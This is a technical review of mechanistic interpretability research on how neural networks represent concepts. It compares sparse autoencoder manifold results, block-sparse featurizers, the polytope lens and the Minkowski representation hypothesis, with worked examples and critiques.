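An ordinary sparse autoencoder can't use negative coefficients, so two perpendicular latents can reach only a quarter of a circle centred on the origin. Adding a third vector in the same plane would break the limit of 1/3, because among any three unit vectors in a plane, two have a dot product of at least 0.5 in absolute value. The decoder's constant offset could shift the circle so that both coefficients stay positive. But the decoder adds this offset to every activation, so to cancel it, both latents would have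 to fire on every text that doesn't mention a day. The circles in real models may be easier to capture because they are part of a cone, which fits between three perpendicular vectors if it is narrow enough.

### A benchmark with known shapes

To see how trained autoencoders represent manifolds, Bhalla and colleagues made artificial data from eight kinds of shape: circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls (rolled-up sheets), helices, flat disks and line segments. They made six versions of each, scaled all 48 to the same average size and placed them at random orientations in 128 dimensions. Each data point was the sum of one point from each of four shapes. They trained TopK autoencoders with 512 latents on this data, allowing between 3 and 25 latents to be active at once. For each shape, they then picked the few latents whose decoder vectors fitted it best and measured how much of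 the shape those latents reconstructed by themselves.

This score peaked at about four active latents. Unrelated shapes shared latents when fewer were active, and redundant latents fired at each point (dilution) when many more were.

The peak at four is hard to reconcile with the definition of capture. The shapes need an average of 2.6 dimensions each, so capturing four of them should take about ten active latents. A separate analysis of which latents fire together distinguished the shapes most clearly with 8 to 16 active latents, which fits the definition better. The benchmark is also easier than a real network in that all 48 shapes together need only 126 dimensions, so they could fit into 128 without superposition. Their random orientations still make them overlap, though.

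### Results for Llama 3.1 8B

The researchers then trained five types of autoencoder on the residual stream at layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B: L1, TopK, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and JumpReLU, which sets a latent to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold. The dictionaries had 32,768 or 65,536 latents, and most had 64, 128 or 256 active at once. The test concepts included colours, temperatures, ages, days, years and places.

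On average across concepts and autoencoders, reconstruction kept improving as the researchers added latents, even when there were many more latents than the manifold had dimensions. They conclude that current autoencoders dilute manifolds. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary of the study, gives temperature as an example. A latent labelled "Cold weather and its effects" fires at one end of the manifold, and one for extreme heat fires at the other.

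The average doesn't show how much of the dilution comes from curvature. Bhalla and colleagues class temperature and age as lines, and a straight line has only one direction to represent. If autoencoders dilute concepts like these as much as curved ones, something other than curvature must be responsible.

To represent years, most of the autoencoders learned some latents that responded to the final digit, and so fired every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade. The researchers present this as tiling, but it could also be a sensible code made of linear features. With ten latents for digits and twenty for decades, an autoencoder could identify any of the 199 years in the test with two active latents. The digit latents may also reflect Llama's tokenizer, which splits long numbers into groups of up to three digits. "1987" becomes "198" and "7", and the researchers used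 the activation of the last token.

### Finding the latents that belong together

To recover a manifold from its pieces, we need to know which latents represent it. Bhalla and colleagues record only whether each latent is active (s = 1) or inactive (s = −1), and fit the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

P(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ)

Here hᵢ accounts for how often latent *i* fires overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if latents *i* and *j* tend to fire together, given the states of all the other latents, and negative if they tend not to. If latents for "beach" and "ice cream" fire together only because both tend to fire when a latent for "summer" does, they are correlated but their coupling is zero.

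Each regime should produce a different pattern of couplings between latents. Latents that capture a manifold fire together and have positive couplings, while latents that shatter it exclude each other and have negative ones. In dilution, latents for neighbouring days have positive couplings and those for distant days have negative ones. Because the sign varies, the method groups latents by the absolute size of their couplings. It then keeps the groups whose activity varies mainly along a few principal components.

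Similarity between decoder vectors is a less reliable guide. Two latents that capture a circle can have perpendicular decoder vectors, and in the shattered circle, the vectors for Monday and Thursday point in almost opposite directions (cosine similarity −0.90). Bhalla and colleagues compared several measures on nine latents, three each for colours, days and temperature. The couplings separated the three concepts, but decoder similarity did not.

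A much simpler measure, the probability that one latent fires given that another does, worked about as well as the couplings. The test was also small, using nine latents chosen with the help of labels. Decoder similarity can also be useful, since Engels and colleagues used it to find the circles in GPT-2.

The coupling method, applied to a BatchTopK autoencoder with 32,768 latents, recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias without labels. It also found a manifold the researchers hadn't known about, for epistemic uncertainty in scientific text. Position on this manifold reflects the degree of measurement error and imprecision. The researchers report no intervention on it, so it is unclear whether Llama uses it.

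A shattered manifold may be hard to find this way. If one token in a hundred names a day, each of the seven day latents fires on one token in 700. Two unrelated latents that fire this rarely would fire together about twice in a million tokens, so it would take several million tokens to notice that the day latents never do. Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026, *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*) mention that they tried similar coupling methods on their own autoencoders for image models "without great success".

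### Unstable latents and weak steering

Bhalla and colleagues argue that manifolds explain two known problems with sparse autoencoders. Separate training runs could divide the same curve in different ways and so learn different latents. Steering with a single latent could fail because it pushes the activation off the curve.

They have some evidence for the first claim. When they compared autoencoders of different types, the decoder vectors matched poorly, but the patterns of latent activity on any one manifold were very similar. However, two autoencoders that both reconstruct a manifold well will probably capture the same shape, whatever causes their latents to differ. A more direct test would be to check whether latents on manifolds are less stable than other latents. In GPT-2, the unstable latents fired mostly on inputs such as punctuation and word fragments, which don't obviously form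 manifolds. The explanation also fits continuous quantities better than days of the week. Latents for temperature can shift along the curve between training runs, but seven latents for seven fixed points have much less freedom to shift.

The circle of days shows how steering could fail. Adding the Thursday vector to Monday's activation gives a point midway between Tuesday and Wednesday, at only 0.45 of the usual distance from the centre. Subtracting the Monday vector as well would lead exactly to Thursday. The steering fails because it leaves the old value in place, which could also happen if the days were seven separate linear features. Bhalla and colleagues' explanation is plausible but untested, because they didn't compare steering with one latent to steering with a whole group.

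### Dictionaries that are too small or poorly tuned

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* offers a rival explanation, in which the features are linear but the dictionaries fail to separate them. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg use the term "molecule" for a latent that mixes several atomic features. In their Gemini dictionary with 4,096 latents, a single latent fired on the word "transform", on electrical transformers and on the Transformers film franchise. The dictionary with 131,072 latents had separate latents for these. Under their recovery principle, molecules should break up into atoms as dictionaries grow.

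This would also explain why decoder vectors for related concepts form clusters that look like tiles on a surface. In the Claude 3 Sonnet autoencoder, some of the latents near the one for the Golden Gate Bridge are for other places in San Francisco. Peng and colleagues suggest that these latents are molecules that share an atom for the region. If so, the similarity should disappear in a good enough dictionary. They tested this on latents for the beginnings of words, such as "ap" and "ad". The median cosine similarity between decoder vectors fell from 0.144 with 32,768 latents to 0.008 with 131,072. The larger dictionary also had twice as many active latents, so either change could have caused the drop.

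Peng and colleagues argue that atomic features with correlated strengths can trace the same curves. For example, two perpendicular features with strengths of 1 + cos θ and 1 + sin θ together trace a circle as θ varies. They reproduced the curves for dates and colours with small sets of latents, which is very close to what Bhalla and colleagues call capture. The two groups therefore disagree less about the geometry than about what a better autoencoder would learn.

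They also point towards different numbers of active latents. In the benchmark with known shapes, too many active latents caused dilution, which suggests using fewer for Llama. But Peng and colleagues, like Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, suspect that the usual number is too low.

Linear features alone can lead to something like dilution. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 autoencoders on artificial data in which some features were nested within others. None recovered the full dictionary, though reconstruction was nearly perfect. The latents' median cosine similarity to the true features was only 0.5 to 0.7, and about ten times as many latents were active as should have been. Finding dilution in Llama is therefore not good evidence that its features are manifolds.

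Making a sparse autoencoder's dictionary larger may not be enough to capture manifolds. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) model how an autoencoder divides its latents among manifolds, and raise the concern that manifolds could distort this division as dictionaries grow, so that even a large dictionary misses important structure. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) analyses 844 Gemma Scope autoencoders from all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models. Reconstruction error fell faster with dictionary width in some layers than in others, and the geometry of the activations, including their dimension and curvature, helped to predict how fast. But this doesn't rule out linear features, because activations would also have a higher dimension in a layer where more linear features are active.

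Training much larger dictionaries on Llama's residual stream, with different numbers of active latents, would help distinguish atomic features from manifolds. If the latents for years settled into a fixed set as the dictionaries grew, this would favour atomic features. If they kept dividing the curve more finely, it would favour manifolds.

### Dictionaries made of blocks

If concepts occupy small subspaces, an autoencoder could learn those subspaces directly. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, developed block-sparse featurizers to do this for image models. These replace each latent with a block of *b* directions, and each latent's strength with a list of *b* numbers:

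x̂ = z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ + z₃D₃ + …

Here D₁ contains the directions of the first block and z₁ contains its coordinates, which can be negative. For each activation, the featurizer keeps the *k* blocks whose coordinate vectors are longest and sets the others to zero.

A block with two directions could represent the whole circle of days. The length of *z* would show how strongly a day is present, and its angle would show which day. Rotating the two directions within their plane changes neither the length nor the reconstruction, so the block represents the plane rather than a particular pair of axes.

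Fel and colleagues tested three variants:

- The vanilla version learns its encoder and decoder separately.
- The Grassmannian version makes the directions within each block perpendicular and uses the same directions for encoding and decoding.
- The group lasso version uses a penalty instead of a fixed number of active blocks. It shortens every coordinate vector by the same amount and removes those that are shorter than this amount.

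On artificial mixtures of shapes, the best-matching block recovered 93% to 97% of the variance in a shape's contribution, compared with 53% for an ordinary TopK autoencoder. This comparison favours blocks, because a single latent can't represent a circle. Jerpelea and Ananthram made a fairer one by also grouping an ordinary autoencoder's latents after training, according to how they fired. They used 64 straight and 64 curved features, four at a time. The table gives the average share of variance recovered, with the better of two grouping methods:

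| Method | Features occur independently | Features are correlated |
|---|---|---|
| Single latents | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Latents grouped after training | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Blocks | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Blocks performed best, but training still split some features between two blocks with nearly perpendicular subspaces. Changing the number of blocks didn't prevent this, and every feature split when eight blocks were active instead of four. Jerpelea and Ananthram then introduced a rule that makes overlapping blocks compete, which raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 77% to 90%.

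### Description length and the dimension of concepts

The true features of real activations are unknown, so Fel and colleagues compared featurizers by description length, the number of bits needed to transmit an activation to a given accuracy. They used activations from DINOv3, an image model from Meta. The description length counts the bits needed to specify which blocks are active, their coordinates, and the remaining error, plus a share of the bits needed to transmit the dictionary.

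Blocks save bits mainly in specifying which ones are active. Specifying 10 active blocks out of 1,000 takes log₂ C(1000, 10), or about 78 bits, where C counts the possible choices. Specifying 30 active latents out of 3,000 separate ones takes 239 bits. Larger blocks also reduce the error but require more coordinates.

When the message had to preserve 80% of the variance, blocks needed fewer bits than single directions at every dictionary size and sparsity tested, and blocks of two to four directions needed the fewest. However, the formula for counting bits treats every combination of latents as equally likely. A code that accounted for which latents usually fire together would need fewer bits for an ordinary autoencoder, so part of the blocks' advantage may come from the formula.

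The researchers also measured how many dimensions each block used by dividing its total variance by its variance along the strongest direction. Even when blocks had 16 directions available, they used about three on average, and this average stayed between two and four. In InceptionV1, an older image model, a single block covered curves of every orientation, whereas earlier work had found separate neurons and latents for different angles.

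These results may not carry over to language models. Fel and colleagues suspect that block sparsity would be a poor fit if applied directly to language, much as they think ordinary autoencoders are a poor fit for manifolds.

### Whether blocks gather a concept without guidance

Chang and Krutsylo (2026), in *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)*, tested whether having room for a concept is enough for a block to learn it. They also used DINOv3, and trained featurizers with and without labels showing where objects appear in the training images. Their main score, also called capture but defined differently, measures how much of the difference between an object and its background a single block reconstructs.

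With 4,096 blocks of 12 directions each, the score was 21% without guidance and 43% with it. The whole featurizer explained 80% of the variance without guidance and 77% with it. In a separate comparison of featurizers with 75 blocks, AI judges looked at pairs of images that strongly activated the same block. They found a specific shared meaning in 60% of pairs for unguided blocks and 93% for guided ones.

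Some of the benefit extended to object types the researchers had left out of the guidance. At a false positive rate of about 5%, the best single block detected 66% of the image crops containing such an object with guidance and 57% without it.

Information about an object is therefore often spread across several unguided blocks. This may not be a failure, because the model may not have a concept for each object category. DINOv3 might represent a doughnut through separate concepts for its ring shape and its glazed surface, and a featurizer that correctly separated them would get a low score.

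## Regions cut by activation functions: the polytope lens

Directions, curves and blocks describe where a network's activations lie. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) instead describes what the network does to them. It divides activation space into regions, and within each region the rest of the network computes a single affine function (a linear map plus a constant).

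### Two units and four regions

A ReLU unit is off (outputs zero) on one side of a flat boundary and on at the other side. Take a network with inputs *x* and *y*, two units, and one output *f*:

u = ReLU(x + y − 1), v = ReLU(x − y), f = u − v

The boundaries are the lines x + y = 1 and x = y, which cut the plane into four regions:

| Region | Unit *u* | Unit *v* | Code | Output *f* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
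| x + y < 1, x < y | off | off | 00 | 0 |
| x + y > 1, x < y | on | off | 10 | x + y − 1 |
| x + y < 1, x > y | off | on | 01 | y − x |
| x + y > 1, x > y | on | on | 11 | 2y − 1 |

Each region is a polytope, and Black and colleagues call its list of ones and zeros a spline code. The network is nonlinear overall but affine within each region.

Units in later layers add boundaries that bend. A second-layer unit that computes ReLU(f − 0.5) has its boundary where f = 0.5. Where x < y, this boundary is the line x + y = 1.5. At (0.75, 0.75) it becomes the horizontal line y = 0.75. The boundary splits two of the four regions, for a total of six.

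We can also treat the activation at any layer as the input, so that all the later units divide that layer's activation space into polytopes. Within each polytope the later computation is affine, whether or not the network ever produces an activation there. These polytopes differ from the ones attention forms in the Minkowski account, which are sets of possible activations, and from the triangles and pentagons in the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, whose corners are feature directions.

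### The argument for regions

Black and colleagues' first premise is that directions alone can't describe what nonlinear units do. In superposition, a network relies on its nonlinearities to remove interference, which depends on which features are active together. Even if we knew every feature direction, we would have to work out the interference for each combination of active features to tell which later units switch on.

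Their second premise is that a direction keeps its meaning only while scaling it crosses few boundaries. If direction encodes meaning and length encodes strength, multiplying a whole activation by a constant shouldn't change what it represents. But when the researchers scaled up the activation for a picture of a cougar in InceptionV1, the model classified it as a cheetah. The same happens in the two-unit network if a positive output means "cat" and a negative one "dog". The input (0.5, 0.25) gives −0.25, or "dog", while (2, 1), four times as long, gives 1, or "cat". Each direction must therefore be valid only within some range, which the linear account doesn't specify.

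The last premise is that regions don't have this problem, because all inputs in a region go through the same map. Two neighbouring regions differ in the state of only one unit, so their maps are similar unless some weights are unusually large. A network can therefore treat two inputs alike by placing their activations in nearby regions. Black and colleagues conclude that a feature may be a group of nearby regions with similar maps.

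The premise about nonlinear units is correct, but it holds for every ReLU network, including one with random weights, so the existence of regions isn't evidence that they carry meaning. The premise about scaling is weaker because each region's map includes an offset, so scaling can change the answer without crossing a boundary. Along the direction (2, 1), the example network switches from "dog" to "cat" at (1, 0.5), inside the region where both units are on.

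Scaling also works differently in a transformer, which normalises the length of an activation before each block processes it. Doubling the whole activation therefore barely changes the block's output, but changing the strength of one feature relative to the others can still move the activation across polytope boundaries.

### Experiments on InceptionV1 and GPT-2

Black and colleagues tested three predictions in 2022, using InceptionV1 and the smallest GPT-2 model.

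They predicted that a direction with several unrelated meanings would pass through several regions with one meaning each. To look for such regions, they clustered activations from both models with a standard algorithm. Most clusters had a single recognisable meaning, such as a kind of animal in InceptionV1 or strings of DNA in GPT-2. Clustering the spline codes also worked, although a code records only which units are on. One cluster of codes from early layers of GPT-2 contained "http" and "https", and another from later layers contained terms for groups of patients in medical trials.

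These clusters are weak evidence for regions over directions, because we would expect nearby activations to have similar meanings on either account. Black and colleagues also ran a more demanding test on layer 4 of GPT-2. They used non-negative matrix factorisation to find 64 directions, approximating each activation as a sum of non-negative multiples of them. On a strong version of their view, these directions should have changed meaning as they crossed boundaries between regions. Most of them had a single meaning, as did similar directions in InceptionV1. The researchers accept that some directions are coherent across all the regions of a layer.

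They next predicted that boundaries would be denser between different concepts than within one. To measure this, they took pairs of images, counted the units whose state differed, and divided by the distance between the two activations. In the trained InceptionV1, the density was lower for two images of the same class than for images of different classes. The difference was small but statistically significant, and it grew towards the output. An untrained network didn't have a lower density within classes, so training must have produced the pattern.

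The final prediction, that scaling an activation would change the model's answer where it crossed many boundaries, was only partly right. Boundaries were densest roughly halfway between the activation and the origin, and they formed a kind of shell around the origin in every direction the researchers tried, even random ones. As activations were scaled up, they crossed fewer and fewer boundaries, but the predicted class still changed often. Black and colleagues suggest that this happens because even small transformations can move large activations a long way. The offsets could also contribute, as in the two-unit example.

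### Objections and replies

One objection is that there are far too many regions to catalogue. In general position, *n* flat boundaries cut a space of *d* dimensions into

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

regions, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose *i* boundaries out of *n*. For two lines in a plane, this gives 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. A single feedforward block in the smallest GPT-2 has 3,072 neurons that read 768 numbers. If they were ReLU units, the formula would give about 10⁷⁴⁸ regions.

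Trained networks have far fewer regions than the theoretical maximum for deep networks. In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) proved that, on average over random initial weights, the number of activation patterns is at most about the number of neurons raised to the power of the input dimension, regardless of depth. In their experiments, this also held during training. But with 768 input dimensions, the bound is still astronomically large, so Black and colleagues study groups of similar codes instead of individual regions.

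A second problem is that most language models don't have exact regions. Many use smooth functions such as GELU, which multiplies its input by a factor that rises gradually from 0 to 1. The factor is 0.84 at an input of 1, so the unit is neither off nor fully on. Black and colleagues point to an extension by Balestriero and Baraniuk, in which an activation belongs to several regions with different probabilities and the network applies a weighted average of their maps. Black and colleagues left open how to handle attention, which multiplies quantities that both depend on the activations.

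A region doesn't identify the features an activation contains, which is the most important objection for interpretability. Clustering puts each activation in one group, so we would need 1,000 clusters to cover 100 topics in ten languages, but only 110 feature directions. Black and colleagues concede that their approach doesn't yet break representations into parts that we can understand separately. They reply that if every combination of features interacts differently with the nonlinearities, each combination behaves like a separate feature. They also suggest looking for an overcomplete set of directions in the spline codes, so that several directions could be active at once.

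Black and colleagues think regions modify the linear account without replacing it, because vectors in nearby regions usually point in similar directions, and the two accounts agree within a region. The accounts would also coincide if every boundary passed through the origin, because each region would then be a cone, and scaling an activation would never take it out of its region. Black and colleagues aren't sure whether regions are worth the added complexity. Regions may add little if networks mostly use linear representations.

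### Enumerating regions

*AffineLens* (Wei, Qi and colleagues, May 2026) introduced a method that finds every region of a network within a bounded part of its input space. The method starts from one point and records which first-layer units are on. For each unit, it solves a linear program (an optimisation problem with linear constraints) to check whether that unit's boundary touches the current region. If it does, the method crosses the boundary and repeats the check in the neighbouring region. Once it has found all the first layer's regions, it subdivides each one using the second layer, and so on.

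The largest networks in the study had about two million regions. One had four inputs and four layers of 32 units, with 2,294,901 regions. The others show how quickly the count rises with the number of inputs. For one layer of 64 units, with every input between −1 and 1, the method found:

| Inputs | Regions |
|---|---|
| 2 | 742 |
| 3 | 15,800 |
| 4 | 188,312 |
| 5 | 2,149,855 |

Each additional input multiplied the number of regions by more than ten. Wei and colleagues examined only two-dimensional projections for image classifiers, and they acknowledge that the number of regions limits the method. Even small language models have activations with hundreds of dimensions.

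Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, reached a similar scale, finding about five million regions in a network with five inputs and four layers of 16 units. For networks trained on house prices and on small colour images, they stopped after eight million regions, before finding them all. In the image network, they examined only the last two hidden layers, with ten inputs.

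They also proved a result that doesn't require enumeration. In a fully connected ReLU network with *d* inputs, a region has at most 2*d* neighbours on average, whatever the network's width and depth. A single layer with two inputs shows why. Its *n* boundaries are lines, and each is cut into *n* pieces by the others, so there are n² walls between regions. Each wall gives a neighbour to the regions on both sides, so the average number of neighbours is

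2n² / (1 + n + n(n − 1)/2) = 4n² / (n² + n + 2)

The average number of neighbours per region is 2 when two lines divide a plane and 3.96 when a hundred do, and it never reaches 4. So even with thousands of units, an average region borders only a limited number of others. In the trained networks, regions containing training data tended to have more neighbours than the rest, which Gaines and Bi can't yet fully explain.

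### Regions in language models

Individual regions seem to divide activation space much more finely than differences in meaning do. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took pairs of prompts in models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They moved the last token's activation after the first layer in a straight line from its value in one prompt to its value in the other. Between "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same prompt with "in" instead of "very", the output of Qwen2-0.5B hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. Meanwhile, hundreds or thousands of units in the last layer switched sign. The jumps were sharper in larger models and after more training, and didn't occur in models with random weights.

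Janiak and colleagues conclude that activation space has large "stable regions" that each contain very many polytopes. This fits Black and colleagues' proposal that a feature is a group of polytopes. It also means that a single polytope boundary usually has little significance. Janiak and colleagues note that their evidence is indirect because they didn't measure the size of the stable regions or the polytopes.

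In July 2026, Ma and Wolfinger (2026), in *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*, gave regions in language models specific labels. They begin at the last layer, where the score of token *j* is wⱼ · h + bⱼ. The activations for which a given token has the highest score form a flat-sided region. If we set cⱼ = wⱼ/2 and νⱼ = bⱼ + ‖wⱼ‖²/4, then

‖h − cⱼ‖² − νⱼ = ‖h‖² − (wⱼ · h + bⱼ)

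Since ‖h‖² is the same for every token, the token with the highest score is the one whose centre *c* is closest to *h*, after correcting for the token's weight ν. Geometers call the resulting division of space a Laguerre–Voronoi diagram.

To extend the regions to earlier layers, Ma and Wolfinger replace smooth activation functions with ReLU networks that approximate them closely on real data. They also begin with a one-token prompt, where attention is a linear map because the token can attend only to itself. With more tokens, they treat the information from other tokens as a jump that moves the activation from one region to another. Normalisation will generally curve a later layer's boundaries, because that layer receives the sum of the original activation and vectors computed from its normalised version. Ma and Wolfinger argue instead that normalisation leaves the regions intact, on the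 grounds that it changes only an activation's length.

The label of a region is the token that the model would predict if the current token attended only to itself in the remaining layers. Ma and Wolfinger find the label by running those layers with attention restricted in this way. Because they never count regions or compute their boundaries, they could work with models as large as Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B.

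They tested the labels on prompts with misleading information, such as a fictional world in which Marseille and Lyon have swapped names, followed by a question about which city the Louvre is in. Llama answered correctly at most 2% of the time. The labels at layer 20 were correct for 13% of prompts about Paris, 28% about London and 36% about Berlin. The logit lens, a common method that applies the model's output matrix directly to a layer's activations, was correct for 7%, 19% and 1% at the same layer.

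This shows that the middle layers often contain the right answer even when the model outputs a wrong one, but not that regions are the right unit, because the method is a restricted forward pass that we could describe without them. Ma and Wolfinger's direct comparison of definitions is inconclusive. In Phi-2, a linear probe separated animals from plants with an error of 11.1% using their representation of regions and 12.1% using rescaled token vectors, but in Gemma 2 2B the token vectors gave the lower error, 8.7% against 10.8%.

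They also propose a score for whether one concept includes another, as "animal" includes "dog". The theorem behind it can't be right as stated, because it implies that one token's region can lie inside another's, but these regions never overlap. The score may still be useful. In Phi-2, it identified 59% to 88% of such relations, depending on the category, compared with about 50% for random words.

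*From Directions to Regions* (2026) also divides the activations of language models into regions, but it does so by clustering the activations, not by where units switch on. Researchers could test whether the boundaries themselves matter by moving an activation just across one and comparing the effect with that of an equally long step inside the region. Ma and Wolfinger haven't yet tried to use their regions to change a model's behaviour.

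## The Minkowski representation hypothesis

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Into the Rabbit Hull* that an activation is a sum of points from several polytopes (flat-sided shapes) whose corners stand for concepts. They call this the Minkowski representation hypothesis, after the Minkowski sum, which adds every point of one set to every point of another. The hypothesis concerns how a network builds an activation, whereas the polytope lens divides activation space according to what later layers do with an activation.

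### Correlated directions in an image model

The hypothesis came from a study of DINOv2, an image model from Meta. The study used a version that divides an image into a 16 × 16 grid of patches and treats each patch as a token. Five extra tokens carry information about the whole image, bringing the total to 261. Each token's activation has 768 numbers.

Fel and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 32,000 latents on activations from 1.4 million images. With about eight latents active per token, it explained more than 88% of the variance. Under the usual definition of the linear representation hypothesis, the autoencoder's decoder vectors should be nearly orthogonal. For comparison, the researchers searched for the most spread-out arrangement of 32,000 vectors in 768 dimensions, and found one in which no two had a cosine similarity above 0.066 in absolute value. The trained decoder vectors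 were less spread out than even random vectors. Most pairs were close to orthogonal, but some latents formed tight clusters of similar directions, and other pairs pointed in nearly opposite directions, such as the latents for white and black shirts. Three latents fired across the whole dataset rather than sparsely, and encoded whether a patch was on the left, on the right or at the bottom.

The opposite pairs are easy to reconcile with linear features. An autoencoder's latents can't be negative, so it needs two latents with opposite decoder vectors to represent both positive and negative values along one direction.

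Some of the clustering could come from the autoencoder. Fel and colleagues used an archetypal SAE, which requires every decoder vector to lie in the convex hull of real activations (the set of all their convex combinations). In practice, they used the hull of 128,000 cluster centres. According to the Kempner Institute's summary of the method, *Archetypal SAEs*, the constraint was meant to make separate training runs give more consistent results.

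Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, attributed the added stability instead to starting all the runs from the same decoder vectors. On DINOv2 activations for pictures of rabbits, an ordinary autoencoder with that shared starting point was more stable than the archetypal one and reconstructed the activations better. They also found that the cluster centres had an average cosine similarity of 0.298, because the activations share an offset from the origin. The similarity fell to about zero after they subtracted the average activation. Decoder vectors built from such centres can inherit the offset. But an offset would make nearly all pairs of vectors more similar, so it doesn't explain why most pairs were close to orthogonal while a few formed tight clusters.

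Fel and colleagues then examined the activations without an autoencoder. When they plotted the leading principal components of a single image's patches, the patches formed a smooth, connected, low-dimensional set that followed the outlines of objects. The plots stayed smooth when the researchers removed the information about each patch's position in the image, which suggests that position alone does not explain the smoothness. A linear probe could identify a patch's exact position almost perfectly up to layer 8, but by the last layers this information had shrunk to roughly two dimensions, mainly around the third to fifth principal components.

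They took the smoothness as a sign that patches lie between a few landmarks. But neighbouring patches usually show similar things, and linear features whose strengths vary gradually across an image would also produce a smooth plot.

### Groups of archetypes

The hypothesis starts from a fixed list of vectors, called archetypes, divided into *m* groups. One group might contain archetypes for animals, another for colours and another for textures. The convex combinations of the archetypes in group *i* form a polytope Pᵢ. A layer satisfies the hypothesis under two conditions:

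- Minkowski sum: the set of the layer's activations is P₁ ⊕ P₂ ⊕ … ⊕ P_m, where ⊕ stands for the Minkowski sum.
- Block-convex coding: each activation is the sum of one convex combination from each of a few active groups.

Written out, the second condition is

h = Σ (over active groups *i*) Σ (over *j* in group *i*) zⱼaⱼ

where the weights zⱼ are non-negative and sum to one within each active group. A patch of brown rabbit fur might have the activation

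h = (0.8 rabbit + 0.2 cat) + (0.9 brown + 0.1 grey) + (0.7 fluffy + 0.3 smooth)

The ICLR conference version of the paper (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a third condition, that archetypes from the same group should tend to be active together.

Taken literally, the first two conditions conflict, because the Minkowski sum includes a point from each of the *m* polytopes while the coding uses only a few. Fel and colleagues suggest a resolution by describing the activations as a union of Minkowski sums, each over a different selection of groups. The difference affects the tests below, because a Minkowski sum of polytopes is always convex and a union of such sums usually isn't.

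The linear account is close to a special case of the Minkowski hypothesis. Suppose a group has two archetypes, the zero vector and 5*w*. Its convex combinations are the multiples of *w* between 0 and 5, the same vectors a linear feature with a maximum strength of 5 would contribute. Every feature in a real network has some maximum strength, so the two hypotheses differ only where a group has three or more archetypes, or where its archetypes don't lie on a line through the origin.

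Unlike a curved manifold, a polytope has few corners and a filled interior. *Representing Data by a Mixture of Activated Simplices* (2014) compares a cube, where only the corners are extreme points (points that aren't convex combinations of other points in the shape), with a sphere, where every point on the surface is extreme. If the days of the week were the archetypes of one group, activations could lie anywhere inside the heptagon the days form, including its centre. On the manifold account, activations would stay near the circle.

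Fel and colleagues connect their hypothesis to the work of the cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors. In his book *Conceptual Spaces*, a concept is a convex region in a space of qualities such as colour, weight and temperature. If two shades are red, so is every shade on the straight path between them. The archetypes would play the role of Gärdenfors's prototypes. But a linear feature with a threshold also defines a convex region, everything on one side of a flat boundary, so the parallel doesn't favour polytopes over directions.

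### From attention to polytopes

The main theoretical argument is that attention already produces sums of polytopes. With softmax weights, an attention head's average of the tokens' value vectors is a convex combination, so it lies in their convex hull. A matrix *W* then maps it into the residual stream. Because

W(α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + α₃v₃) = α₁Wv₁ + α₂Wv₂ + α₃Wv₃

the result is a convex combination of the projected value vectors, with the same weights. Finally, the block adds up the contributions of its heads, which gives a point in the Minkowski sum of their polytopes.

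Here is an example with three tokens, two heads and a two-dimensional residual stream:

| | Token A | Token B | Token C | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1, score | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | |
| Head 1, weight | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | |
| Head 1, projected value | (0, 0) | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Head 2, score | 0 | 1.10 | 0 | |
| Head 2, weight | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | |
| Head 2, projected value | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | (0.4, 0.8) |

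The block adds (0.5, 0.5) and (0.4, 0.8) to get (0.9, 1.3). With other scores, each head would output a different point of its triangle. If one token's score is far above the others, the head's output is close to a corner of its triangle. Adding every point of one triangle to every point of the other gives a hexagon with corners (0, 0), (2, 0), (3, 1), (1, 3), (−1, 3) and (−1, 1). The block's output always lies in this hexagon.

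Whether the outputs fill the Minkowski sum is harder to establish. Fel and colleagues prove that they do, except for the boundary, which softmax only approaches, if every head can produce any combination of scores. DINOv2 doesn't meet this condition, because a query in this version has 64 numbers and can vary the scores in at most 64 independent ways, while 261 tokens would require 260. A head might still fill its polytope, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary. To fill the sum, the heads' attention weights would also have to vary independently of each other, but all the heads compute their queries from the same activation.

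### Why attention isn't enough

The derivation holds the value vectors fixed and varies only the attention weights. In a trained network, the value vectors are computed from the input's tokens, so a photo of a rabbit and a photo of a ship give the same head different value vectors and therefore different polytopes. The hypothesis, however, requires one set of archetypes for all images.

*MANAR* (2026) also defines a separate hull for each input. It describes a memory module for attention and checks whether each output lies in the hull of that input's value vectors. When the module was added to pretrained image, speech and language models, more than half of the outputs in many layers lay outside the hull.

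Without a fixed set of archetypes, the activations could form almost any shape. For example, if a head attends only to the current token, its polytope is a single point, the token's own value vector. If the value vectors for the days of the week lie on a circle, the head's outputs over many inputs will lie on that circle too, so together they don't form a polytope, even though each output satisfies the derivation.

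To reach the hypothesis, we need the further premise that all the value vectors a head ever computes are convex combinations of one fixed set of archetypes. If vⱼ = Σₖ bⱼₖaₖ, then the head's output is

Σⱼ αⱼvⱼ = Σₖ (Σⱼ αⱼbⱼₖ) aₖ

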